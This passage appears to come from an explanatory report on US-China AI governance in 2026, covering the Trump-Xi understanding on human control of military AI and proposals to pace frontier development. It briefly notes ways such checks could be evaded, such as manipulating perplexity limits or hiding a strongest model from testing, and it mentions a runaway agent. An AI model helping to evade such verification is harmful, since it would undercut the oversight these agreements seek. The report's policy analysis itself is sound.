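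The results on AI were thin. China's official account gave them a single line, and Trump did not say what his "joint guardrails" would be. The most specific commitment came the next day from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke quotes him as saying AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which she calls the lowest bar for cooperation she can imagine.

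Bessent's two versions of the agreement are different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might forbid only an attack on a city or a fleet. Nobody can settle which one the leaders meant, because the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding could still help if it gave a Chinese or American officer grounds to object to a fully automatic system, but neither side could accuse the other of breaking an unwritten rule.

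The two leaders also disagreed about wider rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Roussel and colleagues' model would predict the reverse, since the country ahead in a race should be more willing to pause than the one behind. Trump may think the danger is small or doubt that China would keep its word. Xi's position is also easier to take, because a general call for cooperation doesn't require China to give anything up.

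### Proposals to slow down, and their critics

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Rival governments could start building these tools before they trusted each other, because the work would not require either one to slow down yet. Without the tools, a later agreement to slow down would be hard to verify.

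In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

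One wait of that length would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead if China continued at full speed and the laboratory made no other progress meanwhile. Repeated waits could use up all of it. The potential loss would make the law a fairly serious signal of restraint, although Beijing would weigh it against Anthropic's support for stricter chip controls. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large laboratories can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but the waiting period would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models.

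On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

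A number is easier to put in an agreement than a phrase such as "human control", but its usefulness depends on what it measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also expected a limit based on perplexity to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and can improve its abilities without improving its predictions of text. A government could also cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing and keeping its strongest one secret.

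Zhang and Du, writing for the University of Technology Sydney, think a slowdown is unachievable. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind. Their argument is strongest against an American slowdown that China could ignore. Even then, the United States might lose less than critics expect, because some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and would have less to learn from if the American models stopped improving. The size of that effect is uncertain, and it would shrink as Chinese laboratories got better at developing their own new methods.

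Zhang and Du propose cooperation that does not depend on trust, shared models or a slower pace. Both countries want to contain cyber incidents involving AI before they spread worldwide through shared software and supply chains. Each could warn the other about a runaway agent without revealing how its own models were built. The channel agreed in September would be an obvious place to start.
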